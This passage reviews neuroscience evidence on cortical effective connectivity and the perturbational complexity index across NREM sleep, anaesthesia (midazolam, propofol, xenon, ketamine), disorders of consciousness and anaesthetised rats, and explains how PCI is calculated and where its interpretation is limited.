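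Other studies recorded from inside the brain, using electrodes that surgeons sometimes implant in people with drug-resistant epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Doctors may send brief electrical pulses through these electrodes as part of the assessment. Stimulating the brain this way avoids the click and scalp sensation of TMS, and the electrodes record directly from the tissue around them.

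Pigorini, Sarasso and colleagues (2015), in *Bistability breaks-off deterministic responses to intracortical stimulation during non-REM sleep*, used recordings from inside the brains of eight patients to compare waking with N3, the deepest stage of NREM sleep in the current scheme. In each state they gave 30 pulses of 5 milliamperes at one site and recorded from many others. They excluded electrodes in the area where seizures began, in damaged tissue or at sites with epileptic activity.

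In N3, a pulse produced a sharp peak at the recording sites after 10 to 50 milliseconds, along with a brief rise in activity across many frequencies. A large wave of opposite polarity then peaked around 200 milliseconds after the pulse. During this wave, activity above 20 Hz fell below its usual level. Earlier recordings had linked such a fall to the silence of cortical neurons, so Pigorini and colleagues took it as a sign of an OFF-period, a down-state inferred from recordings outside the cells.

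Activity between 8 and 100 Hz then returned to levels comparable with waking, but it was no longer phase-locked to the pulse, meaning that what the neurons did no longer depended on the pulse in any consistent way. Pigorini and colleagues wrote that cortical circuits in NREM sleep "respond briefly, then hush and forget". The phase-locked response lasted roughly 200 milliseconds in sleep, compared with about 500 in waking, when the same stimulation set off a series of waves.

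They connected this sequence to effective information, the quantity used to calculate Φ in Tononi's theory. If many different inputs lead to the same silence, the state of the cortex no longer shows which input produced it. If activity then restarts at random, the same input can also lead to different outcomes. Both changes reduce the information that one part of the cortex can pass to another.

Two further results link the loss of phase-locking to the OFF-period. In every patient, larger slow waves were accompanied by deeper suppression of fast activity, and phase-locking ended earlier at sites where the suppression came earlier. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the silence caused the loss. The team also could not tell what made the neurons fall silent. They did not record from single neurons or rule out a role for the thalamus, and increased inhibition might also contribute.

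Even in waking, a few electrodes near the stimulated site showed a slow wave and a suppression of fast activity much like those in sleep, yet phase-locking there continued for about 500 milliseconds. Pigorini and colleagues suggested that the rest of the network, which had not fallen silent, fed consistent activity back to the site. If so, one local OFF-period is not enough to end the effect of a pulse unless the areas that could restore the activity also lose their consistent response to it.

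*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* later described similar OFF-periods in unresponsive patients, so the finding extends beyond healthy sleep.

### Do signals still reach distant areas?

The number of sites that responded in the 2015 study is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of the 2005 result, that the signal stops at the stimulated area during sleep. Pigorini and colleagues counted a site as responding if its average signal rose above a threshold, which they varied from 2 to 14 standard deviations above the baseline. Nearly all sites responded at the lowest threshold and about half at the highest. The proportion tended to be lower in sleep, but the difference was not significant at any threshold. The responding sites included distant ones, some in the opposite hemisphere. With eight patients, the team could have missed a modest drop,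 but the signal clearly spread beyond the stimulated area.

Rina Zelmann, Sydney Cash and colleagues found a larger change in 2023. They used 0.2-millisecond pulses to compare waking with NREM sleep at the start of the night in 13 patients. *Cortical Network Engagement Differs During Different States of Un/consciousness in Humans*, from Massachusetts General Hospital, reports that responses in sleep were fewer, smaller and more variable. The changes were fairly even across brain regions. The greater variability fits the loss of phase-locking in the 2015 study, but the two studies differ on how many sites stop responding.

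van Maren, Mignardot and colleagues (2026), in *Directed cortico-limbic dialogue in the human brain*, approached the question differently. Earlier studies had mostly averaged the responses to many pulses, which hides how often a signal gets through. van Maren and colleagues judged each response separately and stimulated most connections hundreds of times over several days. For each connection they calculated a signalling probability:

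P(A→B) = responses detected at B / pulses delivered at A

Within a brain region, a pulse nearly always produced a response, with a median probability of 99%. Over distances of 25 millimetres or more, the median was 67% for fast connections and 21% for slow ones. Thirteen of the 15 patients slept enough for a comparison between states. Across connections, response probabilities in waking correlated at 0.90 with those in NREM sleep and 0.95 with those in REM sleep.

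A correlation of 0.90 means that connections that were more reliable in waking were generally also more reliable in NREM sleep, but the probabilities could still have changed. If three connections carried a signal 90%, 60% and 20% of the time in waking, and sleep halved these figures to 45%, 30% and 10%, the correlation would be 1 even though half of the signals were lost. The wide gap between local and distant connections also makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

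Other measurements in the same study suggest that the actual changes were modest. Van Maren and colleagues varied the strength of the pulses and measured how steeply the responses grew. By this measure, many connections between the neocortex and limbic structures such as the amygdala were 7 to 10% more excitable in NREM sleep. Connections from the hippocampus to the neocortex were about 6% less excitable, and they also carried fewer and weaker signals, with a drop of around 25% to the cingulate cortex. Averaging over connections that change in opposite directions could explain why some earlier intracranial studies found stronger responses in sleep and others found weaker ones.

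These results are compatible with those of Pigorini and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Van Maren and colleagues counted a response if the signal after a pulse was large enough over 250 milliseconds and resembled that connection's typical waveform. A signal that arrived on time and then died away could therefore count as a success in both waking and sleep. Pigorini and colleagues measured phase-locking, which shows whether the pulse still has a consistent effect several hundred milliseconds later.

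Effective connectivity, in the basic sense that distant areas can affect one another, thus largely survives in NREM sleep, and "breakdown" is a misleading word if it suggests otherwise. The evidence better supports a loss of sustained, reproducible interaction after the first signal arrives. Pigorini and colleagues described the impairment in sleep as probably "relative and graded".

The scalp recordings from 2005 may have made the loss of communication look more complete than it was, since the maps showed only the strongest activity. The difference between the scalp and intracranial results may also come partly from the pulses. A magnetic coil induces a current across a patch of cortex, while an implanted electrode drives current between two contacts a few millimetres apart. In waking, electrical pulses caused slow waves near the stimulated site that did not appear in the 2005 responses.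 Pigorini and colleagues suspected that these waves were a local side effect of electrical stimulation. The number of sites that respond to an electrical pulse is therefore an uncertain guide to how far the activity evoked by a weak magnetic pulse spreads.

Epilepsy and the drugs that treat it may also affect the responses. Van Maren and colleagues found no significant difference between connections inside and outside the epileptic network, which is reassuring, but every participant had epilepsy. Doctors place the electrodes where they expect to find seizures, leaving large parts of each patient's cortex unrecorded. Researchers can therefore follow particular connections closely but cannot see how the whole cortex responds.

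The intracranial studies give weaker evidence about experience than the scalp studies that woke sleepers. Pigorini and colleagues could not wake their patients to ask for reports, so they relied on earlier evidence that experience is rarest in the first N3 sleep of the night. Van Maren and colleagues combined stages 2 and 3. People often report dreams from these stages, so some of the preserved signalling may have come from sleepers who were conscious.

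## Anaesthesia, brain injury and the complexity index

Anaesthesia offered a way to repeat the 2005 experiment without depending on sleep. Researchers can control the dose and keep checking whether a person still responds, whereas the same checks would wake a sleeper.

### The first repeat under a drug

In *Breakdown in cortical effective connectivity during midazolam-induced loss of consciousness* (2010), Ferrarelli, Massimini and colleagues stimulated the right premotor cortex of six healthy volunteers, first while they were awake and again after midazolam, a common sedative, had stopped them responding to mild shaking. When the volunteers were awake, the pulses activated several areas of cortex for more than 300 milliseconds. Under midazolam, the response was shorter and stayed local, much as it had in early NREM sleep.

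The evidence that the volunteers were unconscious was that they did not respond. A later report of no experience would also be weak evidence, because midazolam impairs memory.

Ferrarelli and colleagues also summarised the maps of cortical activity as a number, "significant current scattering", which reflects how far from the coil the evoked currents spread, counting only currents that pass a statistical test. It reliably separated waking from midazolam sedation.

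A measure of spread, though, could be high in an unconscious person, either during a generalised seizure or when a strong pulse triggers a slow wave in NREM sleep. Measuring only how varied the activity is would not work either, because random noise is extremely varied. A better index had to be high only when the response was both widespread and varied.

### How the perturbational complexity index works

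Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, designed PCI to meet that requirement and calculated it in five steps:

1. Average the EEG responses to 150 or more pulses and estimate the cortical currents behind them, with a weighted minimum-norm method like the one used in 2005.
2. Keep only the currents that a statistical test identifies as a response to the pulse.
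3. Write the result as a table with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds. An entry is 1 if that place was significantly active at that moment and 0 if it was not.
4. Compress the table with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the methods that shrink computer files.
5. Divide the result by the value expected for a random table of the same size with the same share of 1s.

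In simplified form, the Lempel-Ziv algorithm reads the table as one long string and cuts it into pieces. Each piece ends as soon as it can no longer be copied from earlier in the string. A repetitive string needs few pieces because most of it copies what came before.

The three small tables below are invented examples with four places and eight moments. Each string of digits shows one place's activity over time.

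| Place | Local response | Uniform response | Varied response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11110000 | 11110000 | 11001010 |
| B | 00000000 | 11110000 | 01101100 |
| C | 00000000 | 11110000 | 00110101 |
| D | 00000000 | 11110000 | 01010110 |
| **Pieces needed** | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The count comes from reading each table one moment at a time, from top to bottom. The uniform table then becomes sixteen 1s followed by sixteen 0s. Its three pieces are the first 1, the remaining 1s with the first 0, and the remaining 0s. The varied table has the same number of 1s but divides into eight pieces because its patterns seldom repeat.

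A larger table needs more pieces simply because it is larger, and the share of 1s also affects the count. The final step corrects for both:

PCI = c log₂L / (L × H)

H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here c is the number of pieces, L is the number of entries in the table and p is the share of 1s. H is the entropy per entry, which is highest when 1s and 0s are equally common. A long random string splits into about L × H / log₂L pieces, so its PCI is close to 1.

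This correction works only for large tables. A table with 100 places and 300 moments needs five pieces and has a PCI of about 0.08 if only one place is active for the first 100 moments. If every place is active for the first 150, it needs three pieces and has a PCI of about 0.0015. Real responses are never this regular, so their PCI values are higher.

Noise would have a high PCI if it entered the table, but averaging and the statistical test remove most of it. This is an important difference between PCI and measures that apply the same algorithm to ongoing EEG.

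In one waking volunteer, a pulse of 90 V/m gave a PCI of 0.51. In NREM sleep, the same pulse produced a local response with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse of 160 V/m triggered a slow wave across much of the cortex, but the PCI was still only 0.23.

### Values in healthy people and the 0.31 threshold

Casali and colleagues found no overlap between healthy people who were awake and those who had lost consciousness in sleep or under a drug:

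| State | People | Range of PCI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| NREM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |

The waking values varied little between five stimulation sites or between pulses of 80 and 160 V/m. In the propofol group, the index was intermediate, from 0.34 to 0.42, when the volunteers were lightly sedated and still responded to a loud voice or mild shaking. One volunteer had an index of 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking.

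The sleep and midazolam figures came from recordings the group had already published, including those from 2005. They show that the index can capture the earlier findings, but they are not a fresh test of those findings. The propofol and xenon recordings were new.

The coil's click and the sensation it causes on the scalp could have affected the index as well. Waking and unconscious values diverged most between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the pulse, and sensory responses begin during that window. If these responses are more complex in waking, they could account for some of the difference.

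Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, set a threshold for the index using 150 people who could later say whether they had been conscious. This benchmark group included healthy volunteers and brain-injured people who could communicate. Some were awake, some unconscious, and others were having dreams or other experiences while disconnected from their surroundings.

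To choose the threshold, the team compared cutoffs by sensitivity (the share of conscious cases above the cutoff) and specificity (the share of unconscious cases at or below it). One cutoff gave 100% for both. Lutkenhoff (2020) states the resulting rule as a maximum PCI (a person's highest value across the stimulated sites) above 0.31.

The threshold was drawn from the data and has no special theoretical meaning. It matches the highest value that Casali and colleagues had found in unconscious volunteers. Perfect accuracy is easier to achieve in the group used to choose a threshold than in new people, so the threshold needed testing in a different group.

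### Ketamine and unresponsive dreamers

A person under anaesthesia may stop responding and still be conscious. Ketamine is the best-known example. People often describe vivid dreams after a dose that left them completely unresponsive. If PCI measured only whether someone can respond, it should be low under ketamine, as it is under other anaesthetics.

Simone Sarasso and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 18 volunteers, six for each of three drugs. Under propofol, the response was local and had low complexity. Under xenon, a large slow wave spread widely but uniformly, so complexity was also low. Under ketamine, the response was complex and resembled the one in waking. All the volunteers given ketamine reported dreams afterwards, while those given propofol or xenon reported no experience.

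All three groups were unresponsive, so responsiveness cannot explain why their PCI values differed. The values matched the reports of experience. The xenon result shows why the index has to measure variety as well as spread.

However, different people received each drug, and ketamine acts on the brain differently from propofol and xenon. The complex response might therefore reflect another effect of ketamine. Comparing people who do and don't dream under the same drug would be more convincing, much like the comparison of awakenings within NREM sleep.

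Such a comparison seems possible, because neither propofol nor xenon always abolishes dreams. In *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026) reviewed 157 studies and found that up to 77% of participants recalled dreams in experiments with propofol and up to 70% with xenon. The studies differ in depth of sedation and timing of the interview, which may explain part of the range. With six people per drug, a true rate of nearly 40% could also produce no dream reports.

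The response under ketamine also differed from the waking one. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*, which reused the propofol and ketamine recordings, found that pulses evoked less alpha activity when people were dreaming than when they were awake. Some features of the response may therefore depend on a person's connection to the outside world, even if overall complexity does not.

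### Patients with brain injury

Doctors face the same problem when a patient survives a coma but does not respond. Patients in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but show only reflexes. Those in a minimally conscious state show some signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, but only intermittently. Patients with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed.

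In 2012 Mario Rosanova and colleagues used TMS-EEG with brain-injured patients. According to Ziemann and colleagues' summary of the evidence, responses tend to stay local in the vegetative state and spread widely in the minimally conscious state. Rosanova's team also followed patients as they recovered. In some, the widespread response returned before they could communicate reliably, which suggested that the method might detect recovery early.

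Casali and colleagues used PCI to measure these patients on the same scale as healthy people. They found values of 0.19 to 0.31 in six vegetative patients, 0.32 to 0.49 in six minimally conscious patients and 0.51 to 0.62 in two patients with locked-in syndrome. Only 0.01 separated the vegetative and minimally conscious ranges, and the groups were small.

Casarotto and colleagues then applied their threshold to a larger group and classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious, a sensitivity of 94.7%. Given the sample size, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 82% and 99%. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, used the same threshold with a separate group in Moscow and correctly classified 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients.

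The results for unresponsive patients are harder to interpret. PCI was above the threshold in 9 of the 43 vegetative patients in the 2016 study and in 4 of the 11 in Moscow. These patients may be conscious but unable to show it. Casarotto and colleagues wrote more cautiously that these patients may retain a "capacity for consciousness". Lutkenhoff notes that TMS-EEG separates unresponsive patients into groups with different outcomes, so high values do seem informative. But a better chance of recovery doesn't prove that a patient was conscious during the test.

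The benchmark cannot settle the question because it included no vegetative patients. Its unconscious cases were people who were asleep or under anaesthesia and could describe their experience afterwards. An injured brain might produce a complex response without consciousness, and nobody can check this by asking the patient.

A low value can also mislead. Two of the minimally conscious patients in the 2016 study fell below the threshold despite showing signs of awareness. Damaged cortex may not respond to a pulse, so Casali and colleagues avoided visible lesions and stimulated up to four sites in each patient.

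In some patients, the cortex under the coil is intact but still gives a simple response. In 2018 Rosanova and colleagues, in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, traced this to OFF-periods, in which neurons briefly fall silent as they do in NREM sleep, even though the patients' eyes were open. This may be good news for some patients, because these silences might be reversible, unlike the destruction of tissue.

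PCI has not become a routine clinical test. According to *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026), doctors still diagnose patients by their behaviour, usually with a standard scale such as the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised. TMS-EEG needs specialised equipment, and most patient studies have taken place weeks or longer after the injury. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* describes its use soon after an injury, but in only one patient.

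### Wakefulness and complexity in anaesthetised rats

Pal, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*, found that complexity and connectivity do not always change when a rat wakes up, although they should if they track consciousness.

The team kept rats under sevoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, and delivered a drug to a small area of cortex. Carbachol, which mimics the brain chemical acetylcholine, woke the rats when delivered to the prefrontal cortex, even though they were still breathing the gas. All of them turned themselves upright or tried to, and some could move about freely. Carbachol in the parietal cortex did not wake them, and neither did noradrenaline in either area.

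Pal and colleagues then measured gamma-band connectivity in the ongoing EEG in two ways, as coherence and as how well activity in one area predicted activity in another. Both measures fell under sevoflurane at the higher gamma frequencies and stayed low in the rats that woke up. Average coherence between 125 and 155 Hz was 0.49 in normal waking, 0.37 under sevoflurane and 0.38 after carbachol had woken the rats.

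Complexity and behaviour diverged in the opposite direction. Rats given carbachol in the parietal cortex did not wake up, but the Lempel-Ziv complexity of their frontal EEG rose from 0.78 to 0.97, close to the waking value of 1.0. On this scale, 1 is the complexity of a scrambled signal with the same mix of frequencies, so the values are not comparable with PCI.

This is a serious problem for inferring an animal's state from its ongoing EEG alone. It is a weaker challenge to PCI, because Pal and colleagues did not stimulate the cortex with pulses. Gamma connectivity is based on correlation or prediction, so it could stay low even if the areas could still affect one another. Ongoing activity can also become more varied without the cortex becoming better integrated.

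The main complexity result also came from individual electrodes, whereas PCI depends on how activity differs across the cortex. The team measured complexity across the whole cortex, with up to 29 usable electrodes, in only four rats, all given carbachol in the prefrontal cortex. Complexity rose when these rats woke up, as expected if complexity tracks their state.

It is also uncertain whether the other rats were unconscious. Pal and colleagues judged the animals by their spontaneous behaviour and acknowledged that they could not test whether the immobile ones were unresponsive. A rat that lies still with a complex EEG might be in a state like the dreaming that people experience under ketamine.

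Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021), in *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, gave rats electrical pulses and found that the responses became much simpler under propofol and sevoflurane. This shows that a version of PCI works in rats, but answering the challenge directly would require measuring the response to a pulse after carbachol has woken a rat that is still breathing sevoflurane. A response that stayed simple would be strong evidence against PCI as a general index of consciousness.

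### Can researchers do without the pulse?

Other critics accept that complexity matters but question whether measuring it requires stimulation. Ordinary EEG is cheaper and simpler than TMS-EEG, and it avoids the click and scalp sensation of TMS.

*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) used a computer model of the whole brain to compare spontaneous activity with responses to a pulse. In the model, the conditions that produced complex responses also produced richly changing spontaneous activity. The study then analysed recordings from people who were awake or under propofol, xenon or ketamine. Suitable measures of spontaneous activity could distinguish the conscious and unconscious states without a pulse.

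EEG measures differ in how well they track experience under sedation. Sikka and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis by Casey and colleagues, who repeatedly woke sedated volunteers and asked about their experience. Under propofol, the Lempel-Ziv complexity of spontaneous EEG was lower when volunteers reported no experience than when they reported dreams. Under dexmedetomidine, another sedative, complexity did not distinguish the two. The spectral exponent, which describes how steeply EEG power falls as frequency rises, distinguished them under both drugs.

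Injured brains are a harder test for the index than healthy, anaesthetised ones. In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues compared spontaneous EEG with PCI in 40 minimally conscious patients. Some of the patients had strong delta activity and very little alpha, a pattern more typical of unresponsive patients, yet PCI indicated a capacity for consciousness in every one.

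That result favours using a pulse when the ordinary EEG looks abnormal. But Casarotto's team compared PCI with the strength of particular rhythms, not with the 2025 study's measures of changing activity, which might do better in the same patients.
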